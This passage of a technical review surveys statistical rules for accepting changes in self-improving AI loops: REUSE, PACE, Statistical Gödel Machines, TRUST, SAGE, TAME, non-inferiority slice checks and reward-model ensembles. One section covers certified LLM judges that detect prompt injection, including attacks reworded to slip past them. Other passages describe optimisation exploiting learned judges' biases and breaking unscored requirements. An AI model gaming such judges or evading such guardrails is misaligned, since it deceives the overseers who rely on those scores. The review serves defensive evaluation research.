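REUSE made no false acceptances, but the rule with no safeguard gained just as much. That rule's false acceptances therefore did little lasting damage here, much as in Hu and Tang's whole runs. The experiment also does not show that counting histories was necessary, because the Bonferroni rule does not count them and made no false acceptances either.

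REUSE's large lead over the Bonferroni rule is harder to explain. At the same total error of 5%, with eight candidates tested in each round, REUSE permits less error than the Bonferroni rule from the first acceptance onwards. REUSE also lets a developer pick one candidate on development data and test only that one. This loosens the test considerably and may explain part of the lead. When the reused set had 10,000 examples, the difference nearly disappeared, with REUSE gaining 7.19 points and the Bonferroni rule 6.90.

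### Choosing a judge's prompt under a limit on missed attacks

Developers can also optimise a learned judge itself. Companies use language models as guardrails, which read a message or document and decide whether to block it. A guardrail might look for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions to the model inside an ordinary text. Missing an attack is usually worse than blocking a harmless text, so high average accuracy is the wrong goal. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods, CPS and CRISP, that search for the prompt that lets through the most harmless texts while missing no more than a chosen share of attacks.

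CPS writes all its prompts before it uses the held-out certification set. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA on each to produce 20 prompts. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate, discards every prompt whose bound is over the limit, and picks the remaining prompt that passes the most harmless texts.

The bounds must all hold at once, because CPS chooses among the prompts after seeing their results. If each of 20 bounds had a 10% chance of being wrong, at least one could easily be wrong, and CPS might choose the prompt with the wrong bound. CPS instead gives each bound a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10%.

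This protection makes the limit harder to meet on a small set. The Deepset data set has 149 attacks for certification. With a limit of 10%, a single prompt fixed in advance could miss up to 9 of them and still pass, but one of 20 prompts can miss only 5. On BIPIA, which has 903 attacks, one of 20 prompts can miss about 67, or 7.4%. CPS found no prompt that met the 10% limit on Deepset with either of the two judge models Jawad and colleagues used.

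CRISP uses the certification results to write better prompts. In each round, it rewrites the best prompt that meets the limit so that it blocks fewer harmless texts, and rewrites the most promising prompt that does not meet the limit so that it misses fewer attacks. The examples shown to the rewriting model come only from the training data. Information about the certification set passes through Guess-and-Check, a method similar to Thresholdout:

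1. Calculate an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it is over the limit, reject the prompt without consulting the certification set.
2. Otherwise, calculate the bound on the certification set. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, report the training bound.
3. If it is not, report a rounded estimate from the certification set plus a margin, and record a failed check.

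CRISP divides the permitted error by the number of answer sequences the search could have received, so each failed check makes later bounds wider. The search stops when no useful answer remains within the permitted error. The search does not use the harmless texts in the certification set, so they are still fresh when CRISP makes its final choice.

The table shows the results on BIPIA's test data with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. The starting prompt missed 38% of attacks and passed 93% of harmless texts. An ordinary GEPA run missed 40% and passed 95%.

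| Limit on missed attacks | CPS: missed / harmless passed | CRISP: missed / harmless passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no prompt met the limit | 1% / 78% |
| 20% | no prompt met the limit | 14% / 85% |
| 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |

CRISP found a prompt in all twelve combinations of two judges, two data sets and three limits, and CPS did so in eight. Every chosen prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. In a separate run with a 20% limit, the first rewrite met the limit but passed only half of the harmless texts. After ten rounds the share passed was 83%, and it was the same after thirty more.

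CRISP is not always the better choice. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 10% limit on BIPIA, CPS missed 6% of attacks and passed 84% of harmless texts. CRISP missed 2% but passed only 58%, so it blocked far more harmless texts than the limit required.

Jawad and colleagues also reran CRISP on 50 random divisions of BIPIA. The method is guaranteed to stay within the limit on missed attacks at least 90% of the time. With a 20% limit, it found a prompt in 49 runs, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on the test data, missing 9% of attacks on average. The divisions draw on the same pool of texts, so they are not fully independent, but the result suggests that the bounds are cautious.

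The guarantee covers new texts of the same kind as those in the certification set, but not a change in the mix of attacks, a new version of the judge model, or an attacker who keeps trying. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using 30 attacks and up to 100 reworded versions of each, the CRISP prompt for the 10% limit let through at most 7%, while the GEPA prompt let through 80%. This is encouraging, but the same CRISP prompt also blocks 42% of harmless texts.

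### Betting on each change

Loops that keep replacing an incumbent need a test for each change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same items and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. Each remaining item is a round in a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. The test bets half its current wealth on the candidate in each round, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

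If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach that threshold. The tester can check the wealth after every item and stop as soon as it reaches 20, whereas an ordinary significance test does not allow this kind of early stopping.

The fixed bet makes small improvements hard to accept. Wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the items on which the two differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but its wealth will usually shrink.

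ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solve school mathematics problems, using 40 items to decide whether to accept each change and 120 others to check those decisions. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the 120 items did not rise.

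| Setting | Model size | Rule | Acceptances per run | False | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement available | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| None available | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
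| | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | | PACE | 0.0 | – | 0 |

The figures are averages over five runs in the first setting and three in the second, so 0.3 acceptances per run means one acceptance in three runs. PACE clearly made fewer pointless changes. Its 20-point lead with the 3B model is less certain, because the greedy result had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs. A paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE when the improvement was large. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

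The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five on average. The proof also requires that the items did not influence the candidate, but PACE uses the same 40 items in every round. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this reuse to experiments and claims no guarantee for the whole run.

### Sharing an error budget over a run

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of even one false acceptance in a whole run. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and divide a total error $\delta$ among the tests. One possible division gives test $k$ the share

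$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests the run includes. With $\delta$ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. With PACE's bet, the tenth candidate would have to reach a wealth of 2,200 instead of 20, which takes 19 wins in a row instead of 8.

In a simulation of 2,000 runs that adjusted the settings of a numerical method, a loop without confirmation accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while a loop with the shared budget never did. The shared budget took about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%. A separate 5% test for each candidate achieved the same with fewer evaluations. In other simulations, the shared budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but Wu and colleagues found that nearly all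 the changes it prevented had no effect either way. It also blocked some useful changes, and the final results were worse.

The method needs fresh evidence for each test. When training an image classifier, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 random images per test from a fixed pool of 49,968. They accepted one candidate with a gain of 11.9 points and rejected the next, whose gain of 0.4 points on development data disappeared in the test. New random draws make the test valid for accuracy on that pool, but not for images outside it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a larger agent around this method and leaves open whether such guarantees hold when an agent produces the data it learns from.

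A developer who can tolerate a few mistakes can limit their share instead. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a set tolerance. In the paper's tests, the tolerance was 10 points and the limit was 30%. TRUST becomes more permissive as it accepts more changes, since one mistake among ten acceptances is a smaller share than one among two. Over 30 rounds, the basic version starts with an allowed error of 1% per test and adds one percentage point for each change accepted. A language model can shift some of this allowed error towards promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses badly.

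Gao, Qi and Cui compared the rules on three benchmarks with two models each. Averaging their results over the six settings gives:

| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (better of two versions) | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted almost nothing when it had only 200 validation items. TRUST's lead over greedy acceptance could be luck, because the lead is small and each setting had only five runs.

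TRUST did much better than its guarantee, which is weak because a change that loses 9 points does not count as a mistake. The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much a reused item can inflate a candidate's score. The developer has to set this limit, and the tests used a value equivalent to 2 points. Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for finding the right value from data. REUSE does not need this assumption because it withholds the scores.

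### A lower bound on the total gain

A developer can know that every accepted change helped without knowing how much the system has improved. REUSE therefore calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain from each accepted change and adds up the positive bounds. The developer keeps this running total for auditing and never passes it to the search. The true total gain is at least this large with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

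Adding up bounds is wasteful because it subtracts a separate margin for every change. Suppose three accepted changes each have a measured gain of 4 points and a margin of 3. Their bounds add up to 3 points. Comparing the final version directly with the starting one might give a measured gain of 12 points with a single margin of 5, for a bound of 7. Sun and colleagues also allow this direct comparison, with its own error budget, and a developer can use whichever bound is higher.

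Requiring a minimum measured gain for each acceptance also gives a lower bound on the true gain. In the example with six categories, the error in the average gain was at most 0.103. If the loop accepts only candidates with a measured gain of at least 0.12, each acceptance adds a true gain of at least 0.017, and five add at least 0.085.

### What the guarantees cover

| Method | What it limits | Period covered | Main condition |
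|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting a change that does not raise the score | One candidate | The test items did not influence the candidate |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of any such acceptance | Whole run | Fresh evidence for each test |
| REUSE | Chance of any such acceptance | Whole run | The search learns only the decisions |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted changes that lose more than the tolerance | Whole run | The stated limit on reuse bias is right |
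| CPS | Missed-attack rate of every prompt that passes | Final choice | All prompts are fixed before certification |
| CRISP | Missed-attack rate of every prompt that passes | Whole search | The search sees attack results only through Guess-and-Check |

Each of these guarantees applies only to the score that the developer chose. For CPS and CRISP, that score comes from labels that exist independently of the judge, so the guarantee limits the judge's mistakes to the extent that the labels are right. The other experiments used scores from answer keys, test cases or known labels. If a learned judge supplies the score, the same mathematics will certify only an improvement in the scores the judge gives.

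In the help-desk example, if the measured gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge's one-point error is enough for the candidate to win on 69% of prompts. PACE would typically accept the candidate after about 45 prompts, although customers find its answers no better. A shared error budget would only delay acceptance, to about 116 prompts for the tenth test in a run. If the company bet on customers' ratings instead, the candidate would win on about half of the prompts where the ratings differ, and PACE would have at most a 5% chance of accepting it.

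## Protecting slices that already work: SAGE, TAME and non-inferiority checks

Most of the guarantees for a reused held-out set apply to the average score, which can rise while one slice gets much worse. A help-desk assistant might improve on common questions about delivery but start giving wrong answers to rare questions about refunds. A rule based only on the average would accept that change.

### A margin and a lower bound

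A non-inferiority check on each slice can catch this, but it requires choosing a margin. The EMA's guideline for drug trials, which its 2025 draft would replace, recommends specifying the margin in the protocol beforehand. The choice needs both clinical and statistical reasons, and no single rule covers every case.

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies this test to prediction models, for example when a candidate is cheaper or easier to interpret and need not be more accurate. For one slice, let $\hat D$ be the candidate's measured accuracy minus the incumbent's on the same $n$ items, and let $c$ be the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right. With a margin $M$, the candidate passes if

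$$\hat D - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c-\hat D^2}{n}} > -M$$

The left side is the 95% lower confidence bound for the true difference. Suppose the margin is 3 points, the candidate measures 1 point worse and 6% of the outcomes have changed.

| | 200 items | 600 items |
|---|---|---|
| Items only the candidate gets right | 5 | 15 |
| Items only the incumbent gets right | 7 | 21 |
| Measured difference (points) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
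| Lower bound (points) | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Passes the 3-point margin | No | Yes |

The measured fall is the same in both columns, but only the larger set gives enough evidence that the true fall is under 3 points. Drug trials use a stricter 97.5% bound, which is −4.4 points for the smaller set and −2.96 for the larger, so the larger set would still narrowly pass.

The formula treats the items as independent. Suppose the 600 items are five questions on each of 120 documents, and changes within a document have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 2.2 times as large, which lowers the bound to −3.4 points, so the candidate fails. For this reason, *Beyond Point Estimates* counts results by cluster of related observations.

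### When no drop is detected

Many developers instead test whether a slice has become significantly worse. With the 200 items above, 7 losses against 5 wins is far from significant. Even 9 losses against 3 wins, a measured fall of 3 points, gives p = 0.07 in a one-sided exact test, so a rule that blocks only significant drops would accept that candidate. Such a rule is easier to pass with a smaller test set, whereas a non-inferiority check keeps the incumbent when there is too little data.

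Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the two rules can differ. Suppose a candidate is truly 20 points worse on a slice, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The rule that blocks only significant harm accepts the candidate 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority check.

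They also simulated candidates with one slice just beyond the margin and clear gains on all the others, using 512 items per slice. These are the shares of trials in which each rule accepted the candidate:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fall is within the margin | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No significant harm on any slice | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

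The harmful slice was only just over the limit, so accepting this candidate would do little more damage than the margin allows. But the table shows that the Bonferroni correction can weaken the protection as slices are added. The rule in the second row uses this correction to divide its 5% error among the slices, so each slice needs stronger evidence of harm before the rule blocks the candidate.

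The non-inferiority check needs no correction for the number of slices. An unacceptable candidate is worse than the margin allows on at least one slice. It can be accepted only if it passes the check on that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other slices there are.

Adding slices makes a good candidate more likely to fail at least one of them. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and 6% of outcomes change, it has an 80% chance of passing a 3-point margin on one slice of about 410 items. With ten independent slices of that size, its chance of passing all ten is 11%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 890 items per slice, or 8,900 in total.

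Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test items for each digit. One update raised average accuracy, but their check kept the incumbent in every run. The check used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1 and therefore allows for the worst case. With 36 items at the 5% level, it subtracts 41 points from the measured difference. The incumbent was already about 95% accurate, so even a perfect candidate would have failed the check with a 3-point margin.

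The check also has to account for the number of candidates tested. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and accepted any that passed at the 5% level, they accepted at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

### Why strong slices seem to fall

Developers who want to protect what already works will naturally choose the slices with the highest scores, but those scores are partly luck. Suppose a system is 80% accurate on every slice and a developer tests many slices on 50 items each. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the top fifth of slices will average about 88%. On new items, those same slices will average 80%, even though the system has not changed.

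If the developer compares the candidate's new score with the incumbent's old one, a candidate that is just as good will appear to have lost 8 points. The developer can avoid this by drawing new items for the chosen slices and running both versions on them, which removes the incumbent's lucky score from the comparison.

Using the same items for both versions also makes the comparison more precise, because each item's difficulty affects both scores. In the worked example, the variance per item is 0.06. If the two versions answered different items and were about 90% accurate, the variance would be about 0.19, and the developer would need three times as many items.

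A regression set built from items the incumbent once solved has the same bias. An item the incumbent solves half the time can enter the set after one successful attempt, but the incumbent still has a 50% chance of failing it on the next run, so an unchanged system will appear to have regressed.

Slices chosen for low scores have the opposite bias and seem to improve. In their study of prompts for the worst-served groups, Marchenko and Somov chose each group from the same test data they used to measure gains. The bias was small, less than a twentieth of the significant gains on one benchmark.

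### SAGE: counting what an edit breaks

An average also hides changes to individual items. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) tracked each test item through prompt optimisation on five benchmarks. On 49 questions about hearsay law, one optimised prompt fixed 8 answers and broke 9, so 17 outcomes changed but the number of correct answers fell by only one. In five of nine comparisons, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change in correct answers.

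Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built an acceptance rule from these counts. It applies to agents that improve by editing a written document of procedures, called a skill. The rule runs the incumbent and the edited skill on the same validation items. A win, counted in $w$, is an item that only the edited skill solves. A regression, counted in $\ell$, is an item that only the incumbent solves. SAGE accepts the edit if it meets three conditions:

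1. The weighted gain $w - \lambda \ell$ is positive, where $\lambda$ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression.
2. An exact test finds that wins outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain, given that weight.
3. The regressions are no more than a fixed share of the items the incumbent solved.

For the second condition, the p-value is

$$p = P\!\left[\text{Bin}\!\left(w+\ell,\ \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right) \ge w\right]$$

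With $\lambda = 1$, this test treats each changed item as a fair coin toss. Five wins and three regressions raise the score by two items, so a greedy rule would accept the edit. But a fair coin does at least that well 36% of the time, so SAGE rejects the edit. Eight wins and no regressions give p = 0.004. Sixteen wins and eight regressions have the same net gain of eight items, but the added regressions raise p to 0.08. With $\lambda = 2$, five wins and three regressions fail the first condition, while eight wins and no regressions still pass the second at p = 0.04.

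The test covered five benchmarks and four models, and SAGE and the greedy rule used the same optimiser and budget. The results for one model, DeepSeek-V4, were:

| Benchmark | Solved items that accepted edits broke, greedy → SAGE | Final score, greedy → SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% → 0% | 34.15 → 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% → 0% | 47.56 → 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% → 3.7% | 81.71 → 84.15 |
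| OfficeQA | 42.8% → 0% | 32.93 → 45.12 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% → 1.9% | 66.58 → 72.92 |

SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same rate in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Most of that gain came from the paired comparison, and the significance test added 2.5 points.

This result is much better than that of Hu and Tang, none of whose stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Fewer regressions cannot fully explain SAGE's advantage, because with the GLM-5.2 model on SearchQA, the regression rate was 2.4% under both rules, yet SAGE's final score was 8.4 points higher. Wang and colleagues give one score per combination without error bars, so chance may have contributed. They also tuned SAGE's three settings on held-out data, which gave it an advantage over the greedy rule, which has no settings to tune.

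SAGE reduces regressions in general but does not protect any particular slice. Suppose the incumbent solves 200 items and an edit brings 40 wins and 8 regressions. With a cap of 5%, SAGE accepts the edit because only 4% of the solved items regressed. If all 8 regressions are among the 10 refund questions, the assistant has lost most of its ability to handle refunds. The cap also applies to the measured regression rate, and the true rate may be higher. With no regressions among 50 solved items, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still 5.8%.

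Wang and colleagues note that SAGE, like PACE, limits errors only for each comparison, not over a whole run. Each edit also only has to match the version before it, so small losses can add up over a series of edits.

### TAME and the choice of anchor

Hamm and Zhang designed TAME for this problem. It accepts a candidate if the average over all slices improves by at least a set amount $\tau$, and if every slice satisfies

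$$\text{candidate's score} \ge \text{anchor} - \eta$$

The tolerance $\eta$ is the loss the developer will accept. The anchor can be the latest version's score, the score at the start of the run, or the best score of any accepted version.

If the anchor is the latest version, it falls whenever the slice does. With a tolerance of 5 points, one accepted edit can take a slice from 80% to 75%, and the next can take it to 70%. Both edits pass because each is compared only with the version just before it, not with the original 80%. Only the required rise in the average limits the total decline. If each edit has to raise the average by 1 point, a system with two slices can accept 14 such edits, and one slice can lose 70 points while the other gains.

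A fixed anchor prevents this because every candidate has to pass against the same number. Suppose no measured score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The current version, whichever edit produced it, measured at most $\eta$ below the starting score. One measurement error may have made the start look worse than it was, and another may have made the current version look better. Its true loss is therefore at most

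$$\eta + 2\varepsilon$$

With a tolerance of 5 points and errors of up to 3 points, the limit is 11 points. It does not depend on the versions in between, so it is the same after one acceptance or a hundred. A record anchor can rise but never fall, and the same argument limits how far the slice can fall below the best level it has reached.

Hamm and Zhang compare the three anchors on a made-up series of edits with exact scores and a tolerance of 2 points. The first six edits raise one slice's score from 50% to 80%. Each of the next 25 lowers that slice's score by 1.9 points and raises a second slice's by 3.5.

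| Anchor | Later edits accepted | First slice at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Start | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Record | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

The latest-version anchor gives the highest average, so a developer who cares only about the average should prefer it. The start anchor keeps the slice near its original level but allows it to lose the 30 points it gained during the run. The record anchor preserves those gains but blocks nearly all other changes.

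Record anchors are also vulnerable to the winner's curse, since a lucky measurement can set a record above the slice's true score. Hamm and Zhang therefore placed each anchor one standard error below the measured score in their experiments. As another way to stop losses from accumulating, Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a total tolerance for a series of releases and letting each release use up part of it.

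### Slices lost and recovered during a run

Hamm and Zhang first simulated loops with six slices, in which edits that helped one slice often hurt others. With 100 items per slice and strong conflict between slices, greedy acceptance led to at least one slice falling more than 20 points below its starting score in 40 to 98% of runs, depending on the kind of simulation. This happened in 20 to 58% of runs when the anchor was the latest version, and in under 1% with a start or record anchor.

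These simulations used smaller samples than the formal guarantee requires. When Hamm and Zhang enforced the guarantee with 100 items per slice, a candidate had to improve the average by 19 points, and the loops accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. With moderate conflict, a start anchor and 1,200 items per slice, the loops achieved 42% of the gain possible with exact scores. With 20,000 items per slice, they achieved 86%. Each decision used fresh items.

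They then tested the rules on a language model, Qwen3-4B, which also rewrote its own prompt. A single prompt had to work for six kinds of mathematics problem, such as multiplication, counting animals' legs and simple geometry. A program checked the answers. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 decisions per run, and counted a slice as lost if its score on a separate test set fell more than 20 points below its starting score.

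| Rule | Average gain (points) | Runs that lost a slice at some stage | Runs with a slice lost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no slice check | 44 | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| Margin on the average, no slice check | 40 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Latest-version anchor | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Start anchor | 37 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Record anchor | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Without a slice check, 13 of 30 runs lost a slice, compared with none of 30 under the start and record anchors. In one of the 13, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the geometry slice fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13 runs, so a test of the final prompt would not have detected the losses.

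How much this matters depends on when users receive the new versions. If they get every accepted prompt immediately, those with geometry questions would have had a much worse assistant for up to 21 of the 50 decisions. If they get only the final prompt, the temporary losses did no harm, and a single comparison with the original at the end would be enough. The start anchor would then have given up 6 points of average gain, and the record anchor 10, for unnecessary protection.

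The language-model experiment does not show that checking edits against a fixed anchor is better than checking them against the latest version, since neither method lost a slice. The anchored loops accepted only about four edits per run, too few for small losses to add up. The evidence that such losses add up comes from the proof and the simulations. Hamm and Zhang also chose the tasks because they conflict. In a trial, 66 of 100 proposed edits raised the average while lowering some slice by more than 5 points. Slice checks should make less difference where improvements tend to help every slice.

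A separate test started from a prompt that was already good and varied how much the measured average had to rise before an edit was accepted. When any measured gain was enough, the true average fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of 120 accepted edits did not raise it. Requiring a gain of one standard error prevented these falls in all 10 runs and barely reduced the final gain. Requiring two standard errors cut the final gain from 3.7 points to 1.3.

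### When strict checks return the original prompt

A check that allows no loss may reject everything. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three optimisers on prompts that required more than a correct answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several paragraphs, the prompt asked the model to reply only in JSON (a structured format that programs can read), cite paragraphs from the text, keep the answer within 20 words and say when the text did not contain an answer. The optimisers received a score only for correct answers. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and measures in advance and used programs to check every requirement.

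After optimisation, the share of HotpotQA answers with valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points, depending on the optimiser. Han and Kim found that 98% of the new citation failures were responses that ended before the answer appeared. The optimised prompts had led the model to reason before answering, and the experiment capped outputs at 200 tokens (short pieces of text). Responses cut off before the answer counted as violating every content requirement.

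| Prompt | Correct, 200-token cap | No readable answer, 200-token cap | Correct, 1,024-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% |

With the higher cap, every response contained a readable answer, and no content requirement got worse by more than about half a point. Responses to the optimised prompts still broke the instruction to output only JSON, because they put the reasoning first. That would be a minor fault if the program reading them can extract JSON from a longer text, but a serious one otherwise.

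Han and Kim also tried a selection check that rejected any candidate with a net loss on any requirement. It returned the original prompt in all nine HotpotQA runs and in four of nine runs on SQuAD 2.0, another question-answering dataset. On HotpotQA, this gave up the entire gain in accuracy. The candidates did fail under the 200-token cap, but raising the cap would have fixed the failures and kept the gain. Finding out why a slice has failed is therefore worthwhile before discarding the candidate.

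The rule was also too strict for the amount of data. In three HotpotQA runs, the original prompt failed by one or two items when Han and Kim tested it against its own earlier results. If an equally good candidate changes four outcomes on each of four requirements, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, it has a 69% chance of showing no net loss on any one requirement but only a 22% chance on all four. A small margin would have allowed for these chance losses.

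Building the requirements into the search, by scoring an output as zero if it violated any of them, worked little better. MIPROv2 returned the original prompt in all six runs on the two question-answering sets. GEPA and TextGrad improved format compliance but lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 6 and 14 points, respectively. With the original prompt, more than 90% of outputs broke the format rule, mostly by adding a marker around the JSON, so format compliance was not a slice that already worked.

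### Raising the lowest slice

Some developers try to raise the lowest slice score instead of protecting every slice. Marchenko and Somov found that gains on this measure are hard to distinguish from chance. The best gain on the toxicity prompts was smaller than chance alone would produce. They also tested toxicity prompts in six languages, where the best gain was 3.4 points, within the range of chance. Only the prompts that look for contradictions between sentences, which covered ten genres, had a best gain clearly larger than chance would explain, at 3.8 points.

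Tracking only the lowest score can also hide a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German fell slightly and became the lowest, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points and the gain was no longer significant. A separate check on each language would have shown the improvement in Amharic and let the developer decide whether the small fall in German was within the margin.

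Dividing the data into more slices makes real changes harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov split the same contradiction examples and answers at random into more and more groups. With one group, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original on the lowest group's score, but with ten groups, none were. Each of the ten groups had a tenth of the items, so its standard error was about three times as large. A developer with a fixed number of items may do better to protect a few slices where a loss would be serious than to check dozens that are too small to measure well.

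### When a learned judge scores the slices

SAGE and TAME both used exact checkers in their tests. A learned judge adds an error that can differ between versions. For one slice,

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} + (b_{\text{candidate}} - b_{\text{incumbent}})$$

where $b$ is the amount by which the judge overrates each version on that slice. Equal biases cancel, but optimisation tends to make them unequal.

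In the help-desk example, suppose the candidate's longer answers about refunds are truly 0.8 points worse on the 10-point scale, but the judge adds 1 point for their length, so the slice appears to improve by 0.2 points. With 600 refund questions and a standard deviation of 2 points, the lower bound is +0.07, so the candidate passes a non-inferiority check with any margin.

A judge's errors weaken the check even when its error rates are the same for both versions, because they make real falls look smaller. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, a fall appears at 60% of its true size. To protect a slice against a real loss of 3 points, the developer would have to set the margin at 1.8 measured points. That takes about 2.8 times as many items as a 3-point margin, if the share of changed outcomes stays the same.

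SAGE's counts are misleading when the judge is more likely to pass the candidate's wrong answers than the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent is right on 80 of 100 items and the candidate on 70. The judge passes 90% of correct answers from either version, but it passes 30% of the incumbent's wrong answers and 60% of the candidate's. On average, it passes 78 of the incumbent's answers and 81 of the candidate's. The candidate gets 10 fewer items right, but SAGE would count more wins than regressions.

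Hamm and Zhang include a known limit on the judge's error in their guarantee. If the judge's average score for a slice is never more than $\beta$ away from the true one, the largest possible loss becomes

$$\eta + 2\varepsilon + 2\beta$$

The judge may underrate the starting version by $\beta$ and overrate the current one by the same amount. With a tolerance of 5 points, and sampling errors of up to 3 points and judge errors of up to 10 on each version, a slice could lose 31 points. If nobody knows how large $\beta$ is, the anchor still prevents the judge's score from falling, but it doesn't limit the true loss.

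Asking the judge which of two versions it prefers overall is riskier still, because the loop then has no score to measure progress against. Hamm and Zhang give an example with three versions and three slices. Version A scores 90%, 60% and 30%, B scores 30%, 90% and 60%, and C scores 60%, 30% and 90%. B beats A on two slices, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. A judge that prefers whichever version wins on more slices could accept B, then C, then A again, and repeat this cycle forever without any improvement.

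Slice checks also protect only what somebody has decided to measure, which did not include sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Hamm and Zhang point out that when two instructions in a prompt prevent the same failure, an edit can delete one without changing any score, leaving no backup if the other fails.

Human labels can reveal the judge's bias on a slice if they cover both versions there. If people label both versions' answers to the same questions, the developer can run the non-inferiority check on those labels without the judge. With 200 questions per slice, this requires 400 labels for one slice and 4,000 for ten. As the first example showed, 200 questions may still be too few for a 3-point margin.

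## Reward-model ensembles: optimising a lower bound instead of an average

Having people label every slice and every new version soon becomes expensive. Reward models cost much less to run, and a developer who trains several can compare their scores. If they give one response very different scores, at least one model is wrong, so the developer should be cautious about optimising towards that response.

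A group of reward models whose scores a developer combines is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ models give to a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

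The second is worst-case optimisation, which uses only the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, the variance of the scores multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two invented responses compare as follows:

| | Scores from five models | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
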